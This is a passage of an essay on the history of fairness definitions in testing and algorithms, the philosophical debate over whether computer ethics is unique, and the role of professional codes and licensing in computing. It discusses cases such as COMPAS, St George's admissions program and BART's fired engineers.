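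This gives 0.8 × 0.25 × 1, or 20%, for the blue group and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 5%, for the green group. When p differs between the groups, a test that makes mistakes cannot equalise all three quantities.

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova published this identity in 2016, during a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica had reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to get a higher-risk score. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differed. In the same year, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for risk scores in general. If a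 score means the same probability of reoffending in each group, average scores cannot be equal across groups both among people who reoffend and among people who do not, unless prediction is perfect or the groups have equal rates of reoffending.

Darlington had found the same two exceptions in 1971. He restated Cleary's and Thorndike's definitions as the first two correlation formulas in the table. Only Cleary's divides ρ(G,Y) by ρ(R,Y), so the two agree only if ρ(R,Y) is 1, which means perfect prediction, or if ρ(G,Y) is 0, which means performance is unrelated to group. In one of his illustrations, group and performance have a correlation of 0.2. If the test's correlation with performance is 0.5, the first definition requires the test to have a correlation of 0.4 with group, the second 0.2 and the third 0.1. So the worse a test predicts performance, the more its scores can differ between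 groups under Cleary's definition, and the less they can differ under Darlington's third.

The 2016 theorems differ from Darlington's in that they apply directly to yes-or-no outcomes such as reoffending. His translation of Cleary's rule into correlations works only under the normal distribution, as Hutchinson and Mitchell note. But anyone who had read Darlington would still have expected the conflict over COMPAS.

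### Why the debate faded

In *The New Definitions of Test Fairness in Selection* (1973), Flaugher explained four of the existing definitions in non-technical language. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* devoted its whole March 1976 issue to the subject, but research on new formulas seems to have stopped almost immediately afterwards.

The main reason was that no one could choose between the definitions on statistical grounds. Cole observed that Cleary's rule mainly benefits the institution, which gets the applicants with the best predicted performance, while Thorndike's and Cole's own rules favour the applicant. Darlington wanted selectors to state their values as a number, k. If a college especially wanted minority students, it would treat a minority applicant's predicted performance of Y as equal to a majority applicant's Y + k. Petersen and Novick likewise wanted selectors to say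 how much they valued each outcome and then maximise the total expected value. These proposals made it clear that the disagreement was about values, but a college could not use a formula to decide what k should be.

A study for the US aviation agency shows where this left people who had to use tests. In *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, Lewis (1979) asked which rule suited the training of air traffic controllers. She simulated 100 samples of 1,000 people, marked 100 people in each sample as a minority, and applied Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's rules. She credited the last two to other psychologists, so there was already confusion over who had proposed what. All three rules worked about equally well, and she found "no compelling statistical reason" to prefer one. However, she drew both groups from the same population, where performance is unrelated to group. This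 is one of Darlington's two exceptions, so the simulation could not show how the rules diverge when groups differ. Lewis acknowledged that real groups often differ, and concluded that the choice had to remain subjective.

Regulators settled on a simpler rule. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, a selection procedure has an adverse impact if one racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. The employer must then justify the procedure. In the worked example, the green group's rate is 20% and the blue group's is 50%, a ratio of two-fifths, so the employer would have to justify the test even though it meets three of the best-known definitions of fairness.

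From 1981 the US Employment Service ranked job applicants by percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice known as race-norming. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 banned this and forbade employers to use different cut-offs for different races on employment tests. The ban affected the fairness formulas because Thorndike's and Cole's rules often require separate cut-offs. But it came fifteen years after research on the formulas had stalled, so it cannot be why they lost favour.

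One part of the programme survived in a narrower form. In 1979 Janice Scheuneman proposed to call a test question unbiased if people of equal ability have the same chance of answering it correctly, whatever their group. Psychometricians call a violation differential item functioning. Test makers could check for it routinely because they could use the score on the whole test as the measure of ability. They still investigate or remove questions that fail. The method is less useful if all the questions are biased in the same direction. In 2001 Cole called the results of the wider research "ultimately disappointing".

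### The admissions program at St George's

While the American debate wound down, Geoffrey Franglen, a member of staff at St George's Hospital Medical School in London, wrote a program that scored applicants and so determined who got an interview. *A blot on the profession*, an editorial in the *British Medical Journal* (Lowry and Macpherson, 1988), reports that the school hoped to save work and make selection more consistent. Franglen studied how the staff made their choices and adjusted the program until, by 1979, its results correlated 90–95% with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the school used it for all initial selections. The national application form did not ask about race, so the school inferred it from surname and place of birth.

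Joe Collier, a senior lecturer who helped to expose the program, describes in *a racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) how the school had missed earlier chances to stop it. A senior committee had reviewed the program and seen nothing wrong. In 1984 William Evans, a junior administrator, warned that it discriminated, and his manager told him to keep the matter confidential. When Collier asked how the school chose its students, the dean told him that he would not understand the program. In November 1986 Collier happened to pass Evans's office while Evans was using the program, and asked him to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The applicant scored 19 as a white man and 37 as a non-white woman. Lower scores were better, so only the white man would get an interview.

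Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law. In 1988 the commission found the school guilty of racial and sexual discrimination. According to Lowry and Macpherson, as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have been refused an interview because of their sex or race. The school offered places to three applicants it had rejected. The commission recommended that all staff who use such a program find out what it contains, and that application forms ask about racial origin so that others can check for discrimination.

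Lowry and Macpherson stress that the program reproduced existing bias rather than introducing new bias, so most of the 1970s formulas could have missed it. If the school had used the panel's decisions to measure who was qualified, a program that copied the panel perfectly would have met Cleary's, Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's definitions simultaneously. Perfect prediction is the other case in which Darlington's conflict disappears, but here it would only have meant perfect agreement with a biased panel, so Thorndike's warning about unbiased measures of performance applies.

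The computer made the discrimination easier to prove, because Collier could change two entries and run the same application again, which nobody could have done with a human panel. But removing the program did not end the wider problem. *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups* followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. After allowing for qualifications and some other factors, applicants from ethnic minorities were 1.46 times less likely to be accepted. A European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names.

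Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum offered a way to classify such cases in their 1996 article *Bias in Computer Systems*. By then, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, algorithmic bias was becoming an academic subject in its own right. They distinguished three sources of bias:

- **Pre-existing bias** comes from social institutions and practices, as at St George's.
- **Technical bias** comes from the limits of the technology. For instance, a screen with room for only ten flights favours the airlines at the top of the list.
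- **Emergent bias** appears in use, for example when people apply a system to a population that its designers did not have in mind.

This distinguishes between the sources of a gap in error rates, which the fairness formulas do not. Depending on the source, the remedy may be to retrain a panel, redesign a screen or stop using the system on people it does not suit.

### What machine learning added

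Hardt and his co-authors' equality of opportunity is the same formula as Cole's, and their equalised odds is one of Petersen and Novick's formulas. This is good evidence for the charge that AI ethics rediscovers what other fields already know. Machine-learning researchers did add general definitions that do not rely on the normal distribution, and algorithms that adjust a model until it meets a chosen definition. They also developed individual fairness, which requires a system to treat similar people similarly. But Hutchinson and Mitchell find a forerunner of this idea in the psychologist Robert Guion, who wrote in 1966 that people with equal probabilities of success on the job should have equal probabilities of being hired.

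Ochigame (2020), in *The Long History of Algorithmic Fairness*, sees a larger change in how fairness relates to accuracy. In the 1970s American insurers equated fairness with accurate prediction, so that each customer paid for their own risk, and by the early 1980s they had used this idea to defeat a federal ban on pricing insurance by sex. Today's researchers usually treat fairness and accuracy as separate goals that may compete. The contrast is right for insurers, but Darlington had already used his k to trade accuracy against representation in 1971.

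The clearest advance since the 1970s is in explaining what causes a disparity. Both the 1970s formulas and their modern counterparts can detect a disparity but cannot explain it, even with unlimited data. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (Suk, 2026) describes a way to separate the possible explanations for a group difference on a single test question. Group membership may affect a person's answer through ability or directly, for instance because the wording is less familiar to one group. Only the direct effect counts as unfair. Researchers draw these paths as a diagram and ask how the same person would have answered as a member of the other group. Collier's experiment at St George's was a crude version of this comparison. It changed the applicant's recorded race and sex but nothing else on the form, including any school results that discrimination might already have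 affected.

Researchers still use the older definitions. Suk reports that independence, separation and sufficiency still dominate fairness research, and that a comparison of the two fields published this year by the psychometrician Ying Cheng mainly discusses definitions of this kind. Borrowing has also become more deliberate. In 2018 Hutchinson and Mitchell knew of no machine-learning equivalent of differential item functioning. *FairTree* (2026) now checks machine-learning models by adapting a method for detecting it, which searches for subgroups in which a test question works differently. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), on the limits of fairness criteria, cites Thorndike as well as Petersen and Novick.

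Causal methods still require someone to decide which paths are legitimate, the choice that ended the earlier debate. Treating ability as a fair reason for unequal results is reasonable when the aim is to measure ability, but a college that wants to make up for unequal schooling may reject that reason. Suk accepts that the diagram cannot settle this, and that the answer depends partly on moral judgements about what the test is for.

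## Did computers need an ethics of their own?

Philosophers debated this question for about thirty years from the late 1970s and never agreed. Their debate is the closest precedent for today's dispute over AI ethics. They also had to argue about what makes a moral problem new, because few moral problems can be written as formulas and checked for a match, as two definitions of fairness can.

In 1976, Walter Maner noticed that cases in his medical ethics course often changed when they involved a computer, and he thought some would never have arisen without one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that he considered calling the new subject "information ethics" before he chose "computer ethics". He defined it as the study of ethical problems "aggravated, transformed or created by computer technology".

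These three verbs express claims of increasing strength. Deborah Johnson, Maner's colleague, accepted that computers transform old problems and give them "a new twist", but denied that they create new ones. In *Unique Ethical Problems in Information Technology*, Maner (1996) gave up the weakest claim, that problems deserve special status if computers merely make them worse. He also recalled that in 1976 he could hardly convince anyone that "computer ethics" was not an oxymoron.

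### Moor's policy vacuums

The most influential case for the field came from the philosopher James Moor. In *What Is Computer Ethics?*, Moor (1985) starts from what a computer is and reasons towards the need for a new branch of ethics:

1. Computers are "logically malleable". People can shape them to do anything that they can describe as inputs, outputs and logical steps in between. The states of the machine can also stand for anything, such as numbers, words, votes or money.
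2. Because logic applies everywhere, computers will spread to almost every activity.
3. As they spread, they let people do things that nobody could do before, and they change the activities they become part of.
4. Often no policy says how to act in the new situation, or the existing policies seem inadequate. Moor calls this a policy vacuum. By "policy" he means personal rules of conduct as well as laws.
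5. People often cannot fill the vacuum by applying a familiar rule, because they do not yet know how to describe what they are dealing with. Moor calls this a conceptual muddle.
6. Computer ethics is the work of clearing up such muddles and then proposing and justifying policies.

Moor's main example of a muddle is the ownership of software. Before a government can protect computer programs, it has to decide what a program is. Copyright law fits if a program is the expression of an idea, and patent law fits if it is a process. If it is more like a bare idea, nobody can own it. The choice also affects the facts, since it determines when two programs count as the same.

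His example of the third step is the American presidential election of 1984. Television networks used computers to project the result, and announced the winner while people in more than half the states were still voting. People had been asking how well computers count votes in a fair election, but now they had to ask what makes an election fair.

Moor held that a basic problem in computer ethics must involve computers essentially, and that people must be uncertain what to do about it. A burglary of office computers does not qualify, because everyone knows what happened and which rule applies.

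He gave a second argument for readers who doubted that a computer revolution was coming. Most of what a computer does is invisible, which can cause three kinds of problems. First, people can hide abuse, like the programmer who had a bank's computer pay him the fractions of a cent left over when it rounded interest. Second, programmers can build in values that users do not see. American Airlines' reservation system sometimes suggested one of the airline's own flights when a better one was available. Programmers may not notice such choices either. The simulator that trained the operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, for example, never produced several independent faults at once, which is what happened in the accident of 1979. Third, some calculations are too long for any person to check, so people must decide how far to trust them, for instance when deciding whether to launch nuclear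 weapons.

Moor gives a good reason to do this work, but a weaker one to think that computers are special. Other technologies leave policy vacuums too, and Johnson's examples include organ transplants, cloning and drug tests at work. Moor's step from "no policy exists" to "existing policies seem inadequate" also matters more than he suggests, because anyone can look up whether a rule exists but people can disagree about whether it is adequate. A rule can apply to computers without mentioning them. For example, a clerk's duty of confidentiality continues when the files move to a computer. Alexander Mussgnug has since criticised AI ethics for a similar tendency to treat its moral questions as new.

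### Maner's six reasons

Maner wanted to show more than that computers leave gaps in the rules. He ranked six reasons for studying computer ethics, from the weakest to the strongest:

1. **It makes people behave like responsible professionals.** Maner rejected this as at worst a disguised call for indoctrination. Even at best, people who know what is right do not reliably do it.
2. **It teaches people to avoid abuse and catastrophes.** He rejected this as well, because horror stories are rare and show only what not to do.
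3. **Computing will keep creating temporary policy vacuums.** He thought this was enough to justify a discipline, though its scholars would always be chasing a moving target. Some conflicts also arise because existing policies clash, and writing more policy would not resolve them.
4. **Computing permanently transforms some issues.** People used to worry only that privacy was shrinking. Once encryption became cheap, they also worried about criminals whose privacy nobody could break.
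5. **Computing creates new issues.**
6. **The new and transformed issues are numerous and coherent enough to define a field.** Maner could only hope for this. He admitted in 1996 that after fifteen years nobody had assembled "a critical mass of self-defining core issues". When he revised the article in 1999 as *Is Computer Ethics Unique?*, he changed fifteen years to twenty and left the rest of the sentence as it was.

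He spent most of the article on the fifth reason. He counted an issue as unique if it essentially involved computers, depended on some property that only computers have, and would not have arisen without them, or at least not in its present form. To test this, he looked for an analogy with some other machine, where people's moral intuitions about that machine carried over easily to the computer. If he found none, he concluded that the issue was unique.

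One of his eight cases is a hospital computer system in Washington, D.C., that counted the days since 1 January 1900 and stored the total in 16 binary digits, which could hold no number above 32,767. On 19 September 1989, the count reached 32,768. The whole system collapsed, and the staff had to work by hand for a long time.

Maner considered two analogies to the hospital's breakdown. A mechanical adding machine can also run out of digits, but he said that it is really a primitive computer. A car's odometer returns to zero after 99,999.9 miles, and dishonest dealers have used this to hide high mileage, but the engine and brakes keep working. In a computer, one corrupted number can make everything else fail. Maner knew of no other machine that fails in this way, so he counted the breakdown as a unique problem.

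### New species of old problems

Johnson's 1985 textbook described the moral problems of computing as "new versions of standard moral problems". She developed the idea in *Sorting Out the Uniqueness of Computer-Ethical Issues* (Johnson, 1999), where she called them new species of traditional moral issues. In her view, each problem belongs to a familiar general kind, such as privacy, property or harm, but may have features that nobody has met before.

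According to Johnson, these features arise because technology changes how people carry out an action. Someone alone in a room can press a few keys and release a virus that disrupts thousands of lives. A customer who buys something from a computerised shop also creates a lasting record, which the shop can combine with others into a profile. Words in an email, unlike spoken words, last unless somebody makes an effort to delete them. Older moral rules were based on a world in which these things worked differently.

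Johnson did not think people could therefore apply old rules mechanically. When websites began storing small files called cookies on visitors' computers, one could compare this to a shop asking for a postcode or to a camera filming every customer, and the two comparisons lead to different rules. With software, she argued, lawyers had no existing right answer to find, and policymakers partly made software what it is by deciding that copyright applied. She also warned that copying old arrangements assumes they were good. Some early programmers thought that software, which people can share without losing their own copy, offered a chance to try something better than ordinary property.

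She calls the problems traditional because we could not otherwise recognise them as moral. If creatures arrived from space, we would have no grounds to call their behaviour wrong unless we could see it as, say, killing or lying. This is a good argument against a completely new morality, but it would apply to any technology, and it does not show how much a new species of problem may differ from older ones.

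Johnson and Maner agreed on more than the labels suggest. Maner's fourth reason, that computers transform some issues so much that they need separate study, is compatible with almost everything Johnson wrote. They disagreed about what follows for ethics in general. Maner thought that the lack of analogies "forces us to discover new moral values", while Johnson thought that existing principles would be enough if people paid attention to the new features.

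*Is there an Ethics of Computing?* (Geoffrey Brown, 1991) supports Johnson on this point. Brown argues that any reason for adopting a totally new value would have to be a value that people already hold, even if they had neglected it. He concludes that new technology extends morality but does not turn it into something else. He thinks computing deserves its own branch of ethics because it brings new objects, such as files, passwords and networks, that laws and moral rules need to mention. Moor's own example of a new value fits this account. He says that creating software now has a value it lacked a few decades earlier, but people value software for old reasons, such as usefulness and profit.

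### The ethics of a profession

Donald Gotterbarn, a computer scientist who later led the writing of a code of ethics for software engineers, thought Maner and Moor had made the subject too broad. In 1991 he wrote that computer ethics made sense only if it dealt with actions "within the horizon of control of the individual moral computer professional". It would then resemble engineering ethics or medical ethics, which deal with the duties of the people who do the work.

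*The Use and Abuse of Computer Ethics* (Gotterbarn, 1992) attacked university courses that collected alarming stories about computers. One course asked what a programmer should do if computer fraud were the only way to pay for medicine that would save her mother from a painful death. Gotterbarn replied that this has little to do with computing, and that calling it computer ethics is like calling beating someone to death with a law book a problem of legal ethics. He also feared that teaching mainly through dilemmas would lead students to think moral questions have no answers. He wanted computing teachers to discuss real cases with solutions throughout the curriculum, as engineering schools were supposed to do. *Engineering Ethics and Computer Ethics* later agreed that computing could learn most from the mature sense of identity that engineering ethics had developed.

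Maner found it repugnant that Gotterbarn had listed the "socialization" of students into professional norms among the goals of computer ethics. He compared this to a university course on sexual relationships that aimed to train students in "high standards" of sexual conduct. He argued that even if the norms are reasonable, a course should teach students to reason about them.

Gotterbarn's law book is a useful test for false examples, and Moor had made the same point with his burglar. But Gotterbarn's narrower definition leaves out too much. A programmer can decide how carefully to test a hospital's system, but not whether software should be property or whether employers may read their workers' email. Those questions are for legislatures, courts and the public. The definition therefore covers the hospital's breakdown, which Maner considered unique, but not the ownership of software, which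 Johnson considered a new version of an old problem.

### Does a missing analogy prove that a problem is new?

A course handout from the New Zealand polytechnic WelTec summarises a gap that the philosopher Herman Tavani pointed out in Maner's reasoning. A technology may have unique features and raise moral issues, but it does not follow that those issues are unique. In the hospital's case, the limit of 32,767 is peculiar to computers. The moral question is what a hospital owes its patients when it relies on equipment that may fail, and hospitals faced that question long before they had computers.

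Maner might answer that he had looked for an analogy and found none, but he discussed only one or two comparisons for most of his cases, and others are easy to think of. A main fuse is a small part and not a computer, yet when it blows it can stop every lamp, lift and pump in a building at once. Our intuitions about such failures also carry over easily to computers, since we expect a hospital to have a backup.

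Maner also required a satisfactory analogy to involve a machine, which rules out most of human history. He thought that computers had created "a kind of stealing that requires no taking", in which a thief removes half a cent a month from each of 100,000 bank accounts and makes $6,000 a year. His only comparison was a dealer in heating oil who keeps back a cup from every delivery, which he rejected mainly because the scheme would make little money. But a difference in profit does not make the theft morally different. For centuries people also took a little from everyone without their noticing, by clipping silver from coins and passing the coins on at full value. Moor had used almost the same bank example and called it "an ordinary case of stealing".

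Maner's example of perfect copying has the same problem. He argued that copying software differs from shoplifting because the owner still has the original, and that photocopies are a poor comparison because they lose quality. He was right about shoplifting, but a pirated book also leaves the author with the manuscript, and a careful printer can reproduce every word. Copyright law had dealt with such copying for more than two centuries.

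Maner's argument about complexity is stronger. Engineers understand aeroplanes through physical laws that describe lift and thrust, but he knew of no comparable laws for software. Testing every possible input to a simple form with a name, an address and a telephone number would take about 10⁶⁶ trials, so programmers test a few values and hope that these are representative. The duty to test a dangerous product is old, but the difficulty of fulfilling it may be new, since the builders of earlier machines rarely fell so far short of being able to test them fully.

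Failing to find an analogy can still be evidence of novelty if many people have searched hard. Lawyers spent years trying to fit software into copyright, patent and trade-secret law, and Johnson reports that this was enormously difficult because nothing with the same features had existed before. Their difficulty is better evidence of novelty than one philosopher's list, but they eventually extended existing law without adding new moral values. Finding an analogy also proves little by itself, because any two things are alike in some way. An analogy helps only if the new case shares whatever made the old rule right.

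### Global ethics or ordinary ethics?

By the late 1990s, two philosophers had predicted, for opposite reasons, that computer ethics would disappear as a separate branch of ethics. Krystyna Górniak-Kocikowska argued in 1995 that it would grow into a global ethics that applied to everyone. She thought that Bentham and Kant had developed their theories in response to the printing press, and that computers would also lead to a new theory. She also argued that, because networks cross borders, rules about computers cannot work unless most users everywhere respect them.

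Johnson predicted in 1999 that computer ethics would dissolve into ordinary ethics. Once everyone used computers for everything, problems about computers would simply be moral problems, and people would approach them with the principles they already had. *The development of computer ethics* (2000) found that the issues in computing were already "qualitatively similar" to those in medicine and business.

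Górniak-Kocikowska's argument is weak at one step, because rules may need worldwide support to work well and still not get it. Bynum's article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that on the internet the American guarantee of free speech is "just a 'local law'". Yet he thinks that later developments appear to confirm Górniak-Kocikowska's prediction, mainly on the evidence of two philosophical theories, one of which is his own.

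The other is by Luciano Floridi, who developed it partly with the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. In *Mapping the foundationalist debate in computer ethics*, Floridi and Sanders (2002) sorted the dispute into five positions and argued that their own avoided the faults of the others.

| Position | Main claim | Main representative | Objection or difficulty, according to Floridi and Sanders |
|---|---|---|---|
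| No resolution | The problems are dilemmas without solutions, and the field has no foundation | Donn Parker | People do solve them, through laws and professional standards |
| Professional | Computer ethics is the ethics of an occupation | Gotterbarn | Privacy and copying concern everyone |
| Radical | The problems are unique and need a new approach | Maner | None of his cases is uncontroversially unique |
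| Conservative | The problems are new species of old ones, and existing theories suffice | Johnson | It does not say which theory to apply, or ask what ethics could learn from computing |
| Innovative | Computing shows the limits of existing theories and supports a new one alongside them | Floridi and Sanders | Their theory does not directly solve practical problems |

Parker based his position on a 1977 survey in which he asked professionals from several fields to judge 47 short cases. In one, a police clerk sent a company the arrest records of its new employees as a favour, and nine of the 33 people who analysed it saw no ethical issue. Gotterbarn reports that Parker inferred from such disagreement that there was no such thing as computer ethics. Floridi and Sanders reply that by this reasoning one could poll the supporters of two cricket teams and conclude that neither side will win. Gotterbarn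 adds that Parker's later collection kept only the cases on which people had disagreed most.

Their most useful objection to Maner is that unique topics do not make a discipline unique. Environmental ethics and medical ethics share a concern for the value of life, but they are separate fields because their aims and methods differ. A field can therefore justify its existence without having any unique problems, and Maner did not need to prove his fifth reason.

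Their objection to Johnson is less convincing. They complain that she does not choose between theories such as Kant's and utilitarianism. But doctors and lawyers settle many practical questions without making that choice, and Johnson's view needs only principles that several theories share. Their own theory, information ethics, treats everything that exists as an information object with some minimal moral worth, and counts damage to such objects as evil. A person, a river and a database would all have this worth, though other considerations can override it. The theory is new, but it gives little help in deciding who may copy a program or read an arrest record.

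### How the debate ended

Johnson's prediction came closer to the truth. People who argue about computers and AI still mostly appeal to fairness, privacy, harm and responsibility, and no new theory has replaced the older ones. The best evidence for Górniak-Kocikowska's view is that UNESCO's member states, 193 at the time, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021. But the recommendation relies on human rights and human dignity, which are much older than computers, and countries can ignore it. Johnson was wrong about the field itself, however, because many of the moral questions of computing became the subject of another specialist field with a new name instead of merging into ordinary ethics.

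The participants appear to have abandoned the debate without settling it. The latest contributions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy date from 2007. The two sides had moved closer by then. Maner no longer included problems that computers only aggravate, and Johnson had accepted that computers raise specific questions nobody could have asked before, such as whether the law should protect the ownership of software.

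The remaining dispute was partly about how to describe a problem. The same case can raise a new question, "Who may copy a program?", or an old one, "Who may profit from another person's work?" *Foundational issues in information ethics* also notes that the claim of uniqueness had several meanings. One was that some acts with computers have moral qualities that no other act has. That claim is much bolder than Moor's, and the policy vacuums he described do not support it.

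Gotterbarn asked why there should be computer ethics when there is no printing-press ethics or tractor ethics. Printing left policy vacuums, and governments eventually filled one of them with copyright law, without a separate branch of philosophy for printing. A lasting group of specialists makes more sense if a technology keeps producing policy vacuums faster than courts and professions can fill them. Moor's argument that computers are malleable gives some reason to expect this of them, even if none of the problems they raise is unique.

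## What have codes of ethics done for the computing profession?

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) published its first ethical guidelines in 1966. Donald Gotterbarn, who thought computer ethics should deal with the duties of computing professionals, led the work on a code for software engineers in 1998 and on the ACM's latest code in 2018. The ACM's codes give professionals a shared standard to teach and cite, but someone who breaks them can still work as a programmer. The codes also offer little protection to people who risk their jobs by following them.

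### How public safety came before the client

Professionals' specialist skills and knowledge give them power over clients and the public. Boddington (2017) explains in *Codes of Professional Ethics* that codes are meant to limit the misuse of that power. American engineers' first codes focused mainly on the client. In 1912 the American Institute of Electrical Engineers decided that an engineer should "consider the protection of a client's or employer's interests his first professional obligation". Engineers who found a dangerous defect had to try to fix it and tell the client or employer, but the code did not require them to warn anyone else. Early codes also shielded engineers from competition, for instance with rules against advertising and undercutting a colleague's fees.

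Public safety gained importance slowly in engineering codes. In 1947 the Engineers' Council for Professional Development, a joint body of the main engineering societies, asked engineers to have "due regard" for public safety. In 1974 it told them to "hold paramount" the safety, health and welfare of the public, and other American engineering societies adopted similar wording. Under the new wording, an engineer could no longer weigh public safety against a client's wishes and decide in the client's favour.

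Engineers sometimes appealed to safety for their own benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, and defended the ban in court by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous work. The US Supreme Court rejected this defence in 1978.

### Five codes for computing

Computing societies began with the engineers' codes as models and then moved away from formal discipline.

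| Year | Code | Main change | Possible penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | ACM guidelines | Asked members to consider the public's health, privacy and safety | None |
| 1972 | ACM code | Added binding disciplinary rules | Admonition, suspension or expulsion from the ACM |
| 1992 | ACM code | Replaced the rules with 24 personal commitments and explained each one | Loss of membership for gross misconduct |
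| 1998 | Software engineering code of the ACM and the IEEE Computer Society | Set out eight principles, starting with the public interest | None |
| 2018 | ACM code | Made the public good the primary consideration and asked for special care with machine learning | Action by the ACM against members, including loss of membership |

According to Kremer's notes for a software engineering course, *Social, Ethical and Professional Issues*, professional associations hoped that a code and a review board would deter misconduct and so convince the public that the profession could regulate itself. The 1972 code reflected this hope. One of the ACM's rules required members to tell their employers about any harm to the public that might result from proposed work.

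The ACM gave up most of this ambition in 1992. Four people involved with the new code, including Gotterbarn and Deborah Johnson, explained the following year that the ACM and many other societies had found it difficult to run a system of ethics reviews. They concluded that self-regulation depends mostly on members' commitment. The 1992 code went further on dissent, however, advising members that it may be necessary to "blow the whistle" if managers do not act on a danger. The 2018 code keeps both this advice and the earlier warning that misguided reports can themselves do harm.

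The software engineering code of 1998 came from a joint project with the Computer Society of the IEEE, the successor to the electrical engineers' institute of 1912. The philosopher Michael Davis took part and drew lessons from it in *Eighteen rules for writing a code of professional ethics* (Davis, 2007). Writing the code took almost six years and five major versions. A worldwide call for volunteers produced fewer than 60 names, and a survey in magazines with perhaps 100,000 subscribers brought in just over 60 ballots. Prominent software engineers often misjudged their colleagues, predicting wide opposition to provisions that members later approved by as much as 20 to 1. Members also removed many of the loftier provisions when the drafters polled them.

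The drafters expected software engineers to enforce the code informally, by telling colleagues when they broke it, but rejected formal discipline by a professional association or licensing body. According to Davis, a code for licensing boards may have to permit conduct that a code for personal guidance can condemn. He thinks this explains much of the difference between the two main American codes for engineers, the stricter of which was not meant for licensing boards. Leaving a code without penalties may therefore allow it to be stricter, but it also leaves the public dependent on each professional's conscience.

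The penalties in the ACM's codes apply only to its members, and a programmer it expels can keep writing software. A research project at the University of Oxford pointed out in 2016 that people who develop AI may have no links to an accredited professional body. It also warned that codes can become "mere window dressing", because a code raises a profession's status whether or not anyone follows it.

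### Why the United States does not license software engineers

Licensing could have extended professional discipline to people who don't belong to a professional society. In June 1998 the Texas Board of Professional Engineers became the first state board in the United States to recognise software engineering as a field it would license. Texas had begun to license engineers in 1937, after a gas explosion at a school killed nearly 300 people. There was no software engineering exam in 1998, so the board accepted people with at least 12 years' experience and a set of references, several from licensed engineers.

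The ACM opposed licensing, which its council decided in 1999 was premature and would not make software more reliable. Nobody had established which knowledge and practices were enough to produce safe software, so the public might take a licence as proof of a competence that no exam could measure. Under the usual rules, applicants also had to pass a general engineering exam that covered subjects such as thermodynamics, which few programmers had studied or needed. The ACM soon left the committee through which it worked with the IEEE Computer Society on the profession's future. Davis reports that the ACM gave licensing as its reason and that the committee then had to dissolve.

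The ACM had a good argument against using a licence as proof of competence. But licensing also lets a board punish misconduct. The board can take away the licence of an engineer who falsifies test results, even without a complete theory of reliable software.

Supporters of licensing software engineers eventually got a national exam in April 2013, offered by the council that writes engineering exams for the state boards. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings, and the council withdrew it after April 2019. Demand was low because very few programmers needed a licence. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products, and this exemption covers most professional programmers. Canadian provinces license software engineers, but most Canadian programmers also work without a licence. Anyone who proposes to license AI engineers will face the same exemption and the same doubts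 about what an exam should test.

### Does reading a code change decisions?

A code that no one enforces has an effect only if it influences the people who read it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course, who earned extra credit, and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

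Participants imagined they had just joined a fictional company as lead developer. The researchers randomly assigned 78 of them to read that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture. This group saw a short version of the code and could open the full text. The other 90 read only that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. Everyone then considered 11 short cases, seven of them based on questions that programmers had posted online. For each case, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. One case asked whether they would copy the company's code to a personal hard drive to work on at home.

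The researchers found no statistically significant difference between the groups on any of the cases, among either students or professionals. They tracked how students used the page with the code of ethics, and the result stayed the same when they excluded two students who had barely looked at it.

This is good evidence that showing people the code of ethics once does not have a large effect on what they say they would do, but smaller effects could have gone undetected. In a case about the duty to report a problem, 35 of the 49 professionals who saw the code chose one of the two actions (71%), compared with 33 of the 56 who did not see it (59%). That gap of 12 percentage points could easily be due to chance. But a real effect of that size would also usually go undetected, because a study with so few professionals can reliably detect only differences of about 27 points or more. In other cases,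 the code could have changed very few answers. Among the students, nobody who saw it said they would copy the company's source code to a personal drive, and only one who had not seen it said they would.

The comparison group had also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general appeal to ethics. Only 39 of the 105 professionals reported knowing that the ACM had a code, so most were probably seeing it for the first time. The study therefore doesn't show what happens when people learn a code at university and then work for years with colleagues who take it for granted. The researchers note that they measured intentions instead of conduct. They had planned to ask about real decisions, but people in pilot interviews were uncomfortable discussing their own. Results from other fields are mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite six studies in which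 people with a code made fewer unethical decisions, and two that found no significant effect.

One case was based on Volkswagen, whose software detected when regulators were testing a diesel car and reduced its emissions only then. None of the 19 students who mentioned the scandal would have written such software, and students who did not mention it were significantly more willing to do so. The researchers suggest that teaching developers about notorious cases may work better than giving them a code. That is plausible, but the study did not randomly assign students to learn about Volkswagen, and those who follow such news may already care more about ethics.

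McNamara and colleagues note that some of the real Volkswagen engineers raised objections with their managers but did not go to the authorities, so the engineers did not necessarily lack moral judgement. A code can help someone see that a project is wrong, but the experiment did not ask its participants to risk anything by acting on that judgement.

### What happened to professionals who dissented?

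The best-known American test came from the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway that was to run automatically controlled trains around San Francisco. Three engineers, Holger Hjortsvang, Robert Bruder and Max Blankenzee, thought the contractor was not testing the control system properly. Their managers took little notice, so in late 1971 they went to a member of BART's board. He made their concerns public, but the board voted to support the managers. When the managers tried to find out who had talked to him, the engineers at first denied that they had. BART fired all three in March 1972.

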